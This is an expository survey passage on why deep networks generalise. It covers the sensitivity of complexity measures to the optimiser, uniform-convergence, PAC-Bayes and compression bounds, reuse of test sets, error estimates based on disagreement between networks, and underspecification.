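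Changing the learning rate can even reverse the relationship between a measurement and test accuracy. In another experiment, Zhang and Louis trained on 10,000 pictures and replaced a growing share of the labels with wrong ones, which lowers test accuracy. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as the share of wrong labels grew. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose as that share grew.

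The measures also change after the network has fitted its training set. With SGD, the ResNet-50 reached 100 percent training accuracy after about 27 epochs, and its path norm then slowly declined. With Adam at the same learning rate, it took about 114 epochs, and the path norm kept rising afterwards. The distance from initialisation and the PAC-Bayes measures also kept growing with Adam but stayed roughly level with SGD.

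Zhang and Louis think the likely cause is that the scores keep growing after a perfect fit, and that Adam amplifies this growth more than SGD does. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ratio of path norm to margin also rose, and scaling up the last layer doesn't change that ratio. Networks with normalisation layers have another source of drift. If a layer's output is rescaled to a standard size, the layer's weights can grow without affecting the scores or margins.

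This freedom makes it possible to change the weights enormously without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose that multiplying all trained weights by a constant $c$ has no effect on the predictions. The gradient at the larger weights is then $c$ times smaller, so a learning rate $c^2$ times as large produces an equivalent step. Zhang and Louis prove that a run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay has an exact counterpart with an exponentially growing learning rate and a suitably adjusted weight decay. After $t$ steps, the counterpart's weights are

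$$\tilde w_t=\alpha^{-t}\,w_t$$

for a constant $\alpha$ slightly below 1, and both networks make the same predictions at every step. With $\alpha=0.999$, the weights are about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps. When Zhang and Louis trained a fully connected network on MNIST with such schedules, the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, and the test error hardly moved.

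The PAC-Bayes measure from the earlier table is less sensitive than the path norm to ordinary changes in training. But for a ResNet-50 with fixed settings, its values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical, even though the test errors were far apart. A guarantee based on the functions that random weights produce, rather than on the trained weights, ranked the three datasets correctly by test error.

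### How unstable are the measures?

The path norm of the ResNet-50 is an extreme case. To compare measures more systematically, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on two datasets with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then took all pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors were within one percentage point, and computed

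$$\operatorname{median}\ \big|\log C_r-\log C_s\big|$$

where $C_r$ and $C_s$ are the values of the measure for the two networks. Raising $e$ to this power gives the typical factor between them. The table shows it next to the average scores from Jiang and colleagues' experiment:

| Measure | Typical factor at equal test error | Score for predicting the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 | −0.15 |
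| Tolerance to random noise relative to weight size | 1.3 | 0.32 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 | 0.37 |
| Path norm | 2.9 | 0.30 |
| Distance from initialisation | 4.1 | −0.34 |
| Product of spectral norms | $10^{28}$ | −0.49 |

The path norm typically differs by a factor of about 3, or about 5 for the ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, far less than the million-fold differences in the main example. One reason may be that training stopped soon after these networks fit their data, which left less time for drift.

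A measure can be stable without being good, and the parameter count is an example. The factor also depends on how one writes the measure. Taking the $d$-th root of the product of spectral norms, as before, reduces its factor from $10^{28}$ to about 2.4 but doesn't change the order of networks with the same depth. The factor of $10^{28}$ comes largely from multiplying the norms of many layers, so it is weak evidence of how well the product ranks such networks.

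### The case for keeping them

A measure should be somewhat sensitive to the optimiser. Two networks with the same test error can still make different predictions, so if changing the optimiser produces a different perfect fit, the measure should be able to reflect that. Zhang and Louis accept this but object to measures that change a lot when the predictions stay essentially the same.

The function-based guarantee ignores the optimiser. It depends only on the architecture and the training data, so it is the same for every perfect fit that a given network can reach on a given training set. It therefore can't distinguish the good fits of Liu and colleagues from the bad ones, which would require a measure that depends on the individual trained network.

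The better versions also avoid many of the known failures. Measuring changes relative to the size of each weight addresses the objection of Dinh and colleagues, and the related noise measure is among the more stable measures in the table. For a fixed architecture and dataset, sharpness relative to weight size ranked about 88 percent of pairs correctly when only the learning rate differed. SAM's success is further evidence that flatness can be useful, though SAM could also help for another reason.

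Zhang and Louis recommend that anyone proposing a new measure report how it responds to different optimisers and learning rates, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it keeps changing after the network fits its training data perfectly. Someone choosing between trained networks can more simply compare their accuracy on a few hundred labelled test examples, if those are available. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, even a test set that small could match the best measure.

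## Do mathematical guarantees account for the differences?

Mathematical guarantees account for some of the differences. They can explain why a network that has learned true labels does better on new data than one that has memorised random labels. They don't yet explain why the same network, trained on the same labels, does better from one set of starting weights than from another. The best-known guarantees that give useful numbers apply only to an altered version of the network, which no longer fits its training data perfectly.

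### What a bound promises

A generalisation bound is a theorem about the error $E(w)$ over the whole data distribution. It holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of training set, and usually has the form

$$E(w)\le E_{\text{train}}(w)+C$$

According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, a useful bound trades off the number of training examples, the complexity of the set of classifiers, and the confidence level $1-\delta$. The bound limits the error on new data to the training error plus a term $C$ that depends on these three quantities. A classifier that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error, so its bound is just $C$. A bound is vacuous if it allows an error as high as that of guessing.

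A bound can be close to the true error, and it can rank networks correctly from best to worst, but neither property implies the other. A bound that always equaled the true error plus 60 percentage points would rank networks perfectly but guarantee very little. A bound of 15 percent for every network with a true error between 10 and 14 percent would be close but couldn't rank them.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list requirements for a bound on generalization error. The bound should be small, apply to the network trained by SGD without modifying it, and increase with the share of random labels. It should also change with width, depth and the number of training examples as the real error does. They knew of no bound that met all of these requirements.

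### Uniform convergence

The training error of a trained classifier is a biased estimate of its true error, because training chose the classifier to fit those examples. Uniform convergence gets around this by covering a whole set $\mathcal H$ of classifiers at once:

$$\Pr\Big[\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|E(h)-E_{\text{train}}(h)\big|\le\varepsilon\Big]\ge 1-\delta$$

The guarantee then holds for whichever classifier in $\mathcal H$ training produces. Bounds based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity work this way, and they are vacuous if $\mathcal H$ contains every classifier a large network can represent. The usual remedy is to restrict $\mathcal H$ to classifiers that training might plausibly find, such as those with small weights.

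Nagarajan and Kolter evaluated two well-known bounds of this kind on five-layer networks trained on MNIST, with one example per update. Both bounds combine the layers' spectral norms with the distance from initialisation. As the number of training examples $n$ grew, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but the bounds rose at least like $n^{0.68}$. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by about 60 percent. The bounds rose because the product of the weights' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

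Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in some cases even the smallest possible set $\mathcal H$ fails to give a useful guarantee. In a simple version of their example, each input has one signal number, $2y/\sqrt n$, where $y$ is the label, and $D$ noise numbers drawn from a bell curve with variance $32/D$. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per training example to raise the correct label's score. The signal's weight is then $2\sqrt n$, and each noise weight is the sum of the corresponding noise numbers in the training examples, each multiplied by its example's label.

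With 100 training examples and 100,000 noise numbers, the typical score margins are:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise numbers negated | 4 | −32 | −28 |

Each total varies by about 1. The classifier therefore fits all its training examples and gets only about 4 in 100,000 new ones wrong, but it misclassifies every negated example.

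The negated training set is as likely as the original because the bell curve is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound may exclude some training sets, with a total probability of $\delta$, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, some training set and its negated version both remain. The classifier trained on the original has almost no error on new data but 100 percent error on the negated set, so $\varepsilon$ must be close to 1. This is true even though $\mathcal H$ contains only classifiers that gradient descent finds, all of which generalise almost perfectly.

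Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although its error on random test points was low and fell with more data. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points, which hardly affect the test error but make the bound useless.

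Nagarajan and Kolter's argument depends on bounding the difference between true error and training error in both directions. It relies on a classifier with a low true error and a high error on a training set it never saw. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) consider this kind of failure fairly harmless in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. Existing proofs nevertheless bound the difference in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

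### What still works for minimum-norm fits

Zhou and colleagues replied that one should compare only classifiers that fit the given training set. This removes the difficulty in the example, because the classifier that causes it doesn't fit the negated set at all.

"On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning" (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) analyses linear regression with a few useful input directions and an unlimited number of uninformative ones. As the training set grows, the squared error on new data of the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the shortest weight vector, approaches the lowest possible value, which is the variance $\sigma^2$ of the label noise. Yet among all weight vectors no longer than this one, the largest gap between training error and error on new data grows without limit. Among perfect fits with weight vectors up to $\alpha$ times as long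 as the shortest, the worst error on new data approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. In the limit, a perfect fit with a weight vector 10 percent longer than necessary therefore has an error at most 21 percent above the lowest possible. Small weights and a perfect fit together guarantee generalisation in this setting, though neither is enough alone.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. Every perfect fit with a weight vector of length at most $B$ has a squared error on new data of at most

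$$(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,T}{n}$$

where $T$ is the total variance of the inputs and $\gamma$ shrinks as $n$ grows. A refined version leaves a small number of important directions out of $T$.

The earlier example of benign overfitting had 1,000 training examples, 10 important directions and 100,000 unimportant ones with a total variance of 10. Suppose the label noise has variance 1 and the true weight vector has length 0.5. The shortest perfect fit then has a length of at most about $0.5+\sqrt{1000/10}=10.5$, and the bound without $\gamma$ is $10.5^2\times10/1000\approx1.10$. The actual error is about 1.02. The proven value of $\gamma$ is too large for a guarantee with so few examples, but the calculation shows how close the formula is to the actual error in the limit. The formula also recovers the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues for benign overfitting.

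Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, took a different route. They apply uniform convergence to a surrogate $q$, a second predictor that resembles the trained one, $h$, and split the gap of $h$ into three parts:

$$\big[E(h)-E(q)\big]+\big[E(q)-E_{\text{train}}(q)\big]+\big[E_{\text{train}}(q)-E_{\text{train}}(h)\big]$$

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part. For the minimum-norm solution, $q$ is the solution the same method would have found without noise in the labels. The approach works in linear regression, but uniform convergence explains only some of the result because other techniques have to control the other two parts.

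For deep networks, Imaizumi and Schmidt-Hieber restrict $\mathcal H$ to the small regions where they expect SGD to stay. Their bound contains the radius of these regions multiplied by the product of spectral norms, but not the number of weights. If the product of norms grows with the training set, as in the MNIST experiment, the bound can shrink only if the regions get much smaller.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

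PAC-Bayes bounds grow out of a simpler bound for a finite list of $N$ classifiers. For one classifier chosen before seeing the data, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to any of the $N$ is at most $N$ times as large. Setting that equal to $\delta$ gives

$$E(h)\le E_{\text{train}}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

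The bound with the term $\ln N$ treats all classifiers alike. One can instead divide the allowed risk $\delta$ unequally and give classifier $h$ a share $P(h)$. The term $\ln N$ then becomes $\ln(1/P(h))$, so classifiers with a larger share get a tighter bound. The distribution $P$, called the prior, must not depend on the training data.

The last step replaces the single classifier with a distribution $Q$, for example the trained weights plus random noise. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, build up the bound in this way and arrive at a theorem of McAllester's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

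$$E(Q)\le E_{\text{train}}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}$$

Here $E(Q)$ and $E_{\text{train}}(Q)$ are average errors over classifiers drawn from $Q$. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over the same draws, and measures how far $Q$ is from the prior $P$. It is small if $Q$ is broad and close to $P$. A network whose weights tolerate a lot of noise can have a broad $Q$ with a low training error, so the bound connects flatness with generalisation.

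For small errors, a sharper version is available:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(E_{\text{train}}(Q)\,\|\,E(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. The bound is the largest value of $E(Q)$ that satisfies this inequality.

### The first useful number for a neural network

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used the sharper version to get the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy trained fully connected networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. The prior was a bell curve around the random starting weights. They started $Q$ as a bell curve around the trained weights, then used gradient descent to adjust its centre and width for each weight to minimise the bound.

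| Labels and hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, trained network (%) | Test error, randomised network (%) | Bound (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, one of 600 units | 471,000 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| True, two of 300 units | 326,000 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 17.0 |
| True, three of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 20.1 |
| True, two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 22.3 |
| Random, one of 600 units | 472,000 | 50.8 | 50.3 | Above 100 |

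In the first row, the randomised network has a training error of 2.8 percent and a KL divergence of 5,144. McAllester's formula would give a bound of 24.5 percent, and the sharper formula gives 16.1 percent.

These bounds are several times the real error, but they clearly distinguish networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels. They are worse at ranking the networks trained on true labels. The network with three hidden layers has the lowest test error but the second-highest bound.

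The PAC-Bayes guarantee also covers only the randomised network, which draws new weights for every prediction and no longer fits the training data perfectly. Nagarajan and Kolter give examples where PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous too. They suggest that randomising or compressing a network may smooth away the irregularities around its training points, which would explain why networks altered in these ways have better bounds.

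### Compression bounds

If a network has a description of $\ell$ bits, a prior that favours short descriptions gives it a probability of about $2^{-\ell}$. The KL divergence is then about $\ell\ln2$, so networks that compress well have smaller upper bounds on error. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied this to a network compressed to 358 KB and obtained a bound of 96.5 percent, only slightly below the 99.9 percent error of guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

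Lotfi and colleagues compressed networks much further. They write the weights as $w=w_0+Av$, where $w_0$ are the random starting weights, $A$ is a fixed random matrix, and $v$ is a much shorter list of numbers, the only part of the formula that training adjusts. They then round each entry of $v$ to one of a few levels, which are also adjusted in training. The rounded entries are encoded so that common levels take fewer bits. A thousand entries with seven levels take up at most about 0.37 KB. The network with their best MNIST bound took up 0.38 KB, compared with 6.23 KB in the 2018 work.

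| Dataset | Bound, prior fixed in advance (%) | Bound after pre-training on another dataset (%) | Bound, prior learned from part of the training set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6 | 9.0 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32.8 | 28.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 35.1 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6 | 81.3 | 44.4 |
| ImageNet | 93.5 | – | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column look the best, although they explain the least. They come from training a network on part of the data, centring the prior on that network, and computing the bound from the remaining examples. Lotfi and colleagues found that $Q$ then hardly moves away from the prior, so the bound amounts to measuring the error on held-out examples. It doesn't explain why the first stage of training succeeded.

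When the prior is fixed in advance, the bounds rank several cases correctly. On CIFAR-10, the bound is lower for a convolutional network than for a fully connected one when both have 500,000 parameters. Shuffling the images' pixels removes the convolutional network's advantage, and its bound becomes the higher of the two. With random labels, both bounds are 100 percent.

The compression bounds are less informative about the training method. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best bound on the error was 74.7 percent with SGD and 75.3 percent with full-batch training. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the implicit bias of SGD isn't necessary for understanding why networks generalise. But bounds this far above the real error could easily fail to reflect a difference of two percentage points, which is about how much very large batches raised the error in earlier experiments. The bounds are also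 lower for networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks tend to do better on new data.

### Does a tight compression bound explain anything?

Zhang and Louis call the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues the tightest in existence but doubt that they explain generalisation. They measured the bound's two parts, the compressed network's training error and the KL divergence, on training sets of different sizes. The training error was large and grew with the number of examples until it was close to the network's test error. The KL divergence stayed almost the same for all sizes, and for both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

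The bound is close to the compressed network's test error largely because that network's training error is already high. The fact to be explained is that the uncompressed network has low test error as well as almost no training error. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound may reflect how well the network was compressed rather than why the original network generalises.

Part of the flatness may come from the method. If the number of entries in $v$ is fixed, the length of the code can't change much. Lotfi and colleagues choose this number separately for each problem, so the code can grow when the task is harder. Still, their guarantee covers only the compressed network, and they leave open how to extend it to the original. Two networks that fit the training data perfectly could have similar compressed versions but quite different test errors.

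Newer work tries to overcome these limits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) analyzes trained networks without altering them, and *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses surrogates with certifiable errors. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether rescalings that leave a network's outputs unchanged can help, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) relies on the quality of a network's internal representations instead of its weights.

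### A bound based on functions

In 2020, Valle-Pérez and Louis proposed a bound that doesn't use the trained weights at all. As Zhang and Louis describe it, the bound depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set. One can derive a bound of this kind from the sharper PAC-Bayes formula. Let $P$ be the distribution of the random weights, and let $Q$ be the same distribution restricted to perfect fits. If a share $p_n$ of random networks fit all $n$ examples, $Q$ is $1/p_n$ times as dense as $P$ wherever it isn't zero, so the KL divergence is $\ln(1/p_n)$. The training error under $Q$ is zero, and the formula becomes

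$$E(Q)\le 1-\exp\left(-\frac{\ln(1/p_n)+\ln(n/\delta)}{n-1}\right)$$

The counting bound of Buzaglo and colleagues uses the probability of the true function, which nobody knows. This one needs only the training labels.

Suppose at every stage 90 percent of the random networks that fit the examples so far also classify the next one correctly. Then $p_n=0.9^n$, and for large $n$ the bound is just over 10 percent. If the labels are coin tosses, $p_n$ is typically about $2^{-n}$ and the bound is about 50 percent, which is the true error. The bound therefore rises when the labels are harder to predict.

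Zhang and Louis confirmed this for a ResNet-50. On 10,000 clothing pictures sorted into two classes, the bound rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. It also ranked their three image datasets correctly and fell with more training data at about the same rate as the test error. They estimated $p_n$ with a Gaussian process, which leaves out features that a network learns during training. Those features can matter a great deal on some datasets.

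The formula doesn't include the optimiser or the starting weights of a particular run, so the bound is the same for Liu and colleagues' good and bad fits. The difference between those fits doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits only the average error of randomly chosen perfect fits.

### No bound is close in every case

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proved that some of these difficulties are unavoidable. It calls a bound uniformly tight if the bound is close to the true error for every training method and every data distribution. A bound that uses only the trained classifier, the training set and the set of possible classifiers can't be uniformly tight for overparameterised models.

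Suppose a network can label $d$ inputs in every possible way, the training set contains at most half of them, and training returns a classifier that fits it perfectly. If the training method happened to favour the true function, the classifier's error is zero. If the true labels of the unseen inputs are unrelated to the classifier's predictions, it gets half of them wrong, for an error of at least 25 percent. The classifier and the training set can be identical in both cases, so any estimate of the error computed from them is off by at least 12.5 percentage points in at least one case. Gastpar and colleagues show that such failures affect about half of the combinations of method and distribution they consider.

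By the same reasoning, the training set alone doesn't determine which of two perfect fits is better when they disagree on unseen inputs. Some possible labels for those inputs would make the first more accurate and others the second, and all of these labels are consistent with the training set.

A bound that accounts for the training method can avoid only part of the problem. Suppose inputs are lists of three bits, and the true class is 1 when the number of ones among certain bits is odd. The training examples are $(1,0,0)$ with class 1 and $(0,1,0)$ with class 0. Two rules fit both examples. The first assigns class 1 when the first bit is 1, and the second does so when exactly one of the first and third bits is 1. A method that selects the fitting rule with the fewest bits picks the first. Its error is zero if the first rule is true and 50 percent if the second is, and knowing the method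 doesn't help determine which is true.

Gastpar and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. If a method learns some rules of this kind well from too few examples to determine the rule, no bound on its error can be tight for all such rules. In a version with 11 classes, any estimate of the error is off by about 45 percentage points at least 40 percent of the time, which is little better than choosing at random between the two possible errors. Some neural networks can learn such rules with SGD, though the task doesn't resemble classifying photographs.

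These theorems allow bounds that are tight under stated assumptions. The assumptions can specify the data distributions the bound covers, as Koehler and colleagues do with Gaussian inputs, or restrict the training method enough to rule out the trade-off. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a bound for overparameterised models state such assumptions, but they accept that others may not consider uniform tightness important. The theorems also do not imply that a given bound is loose for a given network and dataset. Comparing the bound with the error on held-out data shows how close it is.

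## What can data outside the training set reveal?

Labelled examples not used in training give a direct estimate of a classifier's accuracy. Reusing the same test examples for years seems to have done less harm than many researchers feared. Without labels, researchers can estimate the error from how often two separately trained networks disagree, but this misses the mistakes they share. Two networks with equal test accuracy can still behave very differently on kinds of input that are rare in the test set.

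### Reusing a test set

A held-out test works for any architecture and training method, and its margin of error is easy to calculate. It requires that nobody used the test examples to choose the classifier, so researchers usually choose on a separate validation set. Choosing this way helps only if the candidates differ in true accuracy. Jordan trained the language model BERT-base 1,000 times to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The 15 percent of runs with the best validation accuracy beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points. Selection worked better for BERT-large, whose runs differed about ten times as much in true accuracy.

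Reusing a test set can in principle be very misleading. Suppose someone can submit predictions for 10,000 test examples with two classes and see only the resulting accuracy. They submit 1,000 lists of coin tosses, flip every prediction in the lists that score below 50 percent, and take a majority vote over all the lists. Each list now agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, so the vote scores about 60 percent. On new examples, they could expect to score only 50 percent.

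Nobody tunes networks this way, but by 2019 researchers had been comparing classifiers on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new test images from the same sources, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They gathered 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images:

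| Dataset and classifier | Original test accuracy (%) | New test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |

Chance can't explain drops this large, because the new accuracies are uncertain by only about one point. Either years of tuning had inflated the original scores, or the new images were harder. The newest classifiers generally lost less than older ones, though they should have lost the most if tuning were to blame. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

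Harder images alone could produce this pattern. In a simple model by Recht and colleagues, a classifier with skill $s$ has the accuracy

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average difficulty of the images, $\sigma$ is its spread, and $\Phi$ is the bell-curve probability used earlier. If harder images lower the fraction by 0.5 for every classifier, an accuracy of 95 percent falls to 87 and one of 90 percent falls to 78. The better classifier's lead grows from 5 points to 9, although both met the same increase in difficulty. This also means that the growing lead could hide a little harm from tuning. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning might have cost all classifiers about the same amount.

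Measured accuracy also depends on how the test images are chosen. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compares three new test sets drawn from the same pool of candidate images, after paid workers had marked which images showed a given class. In the first set, 73 percent of workers had selected each image on average, close to the 71 percent for the original test set, yet accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower in the set averaging 85 percent and 2.1 points higher in the set averaging 93 percent.

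Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to noise in these percentages. With few workers per image, some hard images get a high percentage by luck, so matching the percentages produces a harder test set than intended. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

Yadav and Bottou found a similar pattern on MNIST, using 50,000 previously unpublished test digits. Error rates differed slightly from those on the familiar test digits, but the ranking of classifiers remained broadly reliable. One reason may be the similarity that Mania and colleagues measured between ImageNet classifiers. When classifiers mostly make the same mistakes, choosing among them by test score is less likely to overfit the test set.

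### Estimating the error without labels

If two networks each misclassify a share $\varepsilon$ of the test examples, the share on which they disagree can range from zero, if they make identical mistakes, to $2\varepsilon$, if their mistakes never overlap. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal observed that networks trained on separate datasets disagree at a rate close to $\varepsilon$. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found nearly the same rate for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds. All their networks fit the training data perfectly or almost perfectly.

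ResNet18s trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights had an average test error of 33.7 percent, and pairs of them disagreed on an average of 30.7 percent of the test images. So someone could train a network twice and estimate its error from how often the two versions disagree on unlabelled images.

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Suppose there are two classes, and let $q$ be the share of all possible training runs that assign an input to class 1. Two independent runs disagree on this input with probability

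$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$$

The runs are calibrated as a group if, among the inputs that a share $q$ of runs assign to class 1, a share $q$ belong to class 1. A random run misclassifies the class 1 inputs with probability $1-q$ and the others with probability $q$, so its error rate on these inputs is $2q(1-q)$. This is also the rate at which two random runs disagree on them. The two rates are equal at every value of $q$, so they are equal over the whole dataset.

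Suppose all runs agree on 80 of 100 inputs and are right about them. On each of the other 20, 80 percent of runs choose class 1. The expected disagreement between two runs is $0.2\times2\times0.8\times0.2$, or 6.4 percent. If 16 of those 20 inputs really belong to class 1, the expected error is also 6.4 percent. If only 10 do, the expected error is 10 percent, but the disagreement is unchanged. If all runs are instead wrong about 5 of the 80 inputs they agree on, the error rises by another 5 points, again with no change in disagreement.

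Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a shorter proof for any number of classes. If $q_k$ is the share of runs that choose class $k$, and $y$ is the true class, then

$$\text{disagreement}=1-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_k q_k^2\Big],\qquad \text{test error}=1-\mathbb E\big[q_y\big]$$

The two are equal whenever these averages are equal, and calibration guarantees that the averages are equal. But checking calibration requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though they think it may be safe to assume calibration on data from the same source as the training set.

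Kirsch and Gal doubt that calibration explains why disagreement between networks matches their test error. They trained 25 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration was worse on inputs where the networks disagreed more, even among ordinary test images, and worse still on images from another source. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so disagreement can estimate test error better than the theory predicts. Jiang and colleagues also note that a single pair of networks usually gives a good estimate, although two networks alone are poorly calibrated.

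Two studies designed for other purposes show how far the estimate can be off. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from 300 million other images. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both studies report how often pairs of networks agreed:

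| Networks | Test data | Test error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (Jiang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| ResNet-50 (D'Amour and colleagues) | ImageNet | 24.1 | 16.0 |
| ResNet-50 (D'Amour and colleagues) | ObjectNet | 74.1 | 50.9 |
| BiT (D'Amour and colleagues) | ImageNet | 13.8 | 6.4 |
| BiT (D'Amour and colleagues) | ObjectNet | 48.0 | 25.3 |
| BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | MNLI sentences | about 16 | 6.9 |

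ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Disagreement between models underestimates their error in every row of the table, and for BiT and BERT it is roughly half the error or less. All 100 BERT models misclassified the same 526 of 9,815 sentence pairs. These shared mistakes account for 5.4 percentage points of error that comparing the models with each other could not detect, though some of those pairs are arguably mislabeled.

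The copies of BiT and BERT started from shared pre-trained weights, which may have led them to make the same mistakes. That can't explain the result for the ResNet-50s, which started from different random weights, but they may not have fitted their training data as completely as the networks of Jiang and colleagues did. Pre-training doesn't always make disagreement a poor estimate of error. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained ResNet50s on photographs, art, cartoons or sketches and tested them on each of the four. Disagreement was close to the error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, or networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

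### Equal test accuracy, different behaviour

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT from the same pre-trained weights on the same sentences, varying only the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On new sentences from the same source, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs for which simple shortcuts give wrong answers. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a network that relies on the shortcut will answer that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

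The shortcut works well enough on ordinary test sentences that test scores don't reveal which networks use it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training loss has many minima that such networks are equally likely to reach, so small random differences determine where training ends. This fits a later finding by Juneja and colleagues, cited in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), that the BERTs that rely on word overlap and those that use grammar lie in separate basins of the loss surface.

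D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that have equally good held-out accuracy but differ in other ways. Their image networks differed in the random seed, and some of the BiT copies also differed in how the final training was initialised. The table shows the networks' average accuracy on ordinary and altered ImageNet photographs, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

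| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

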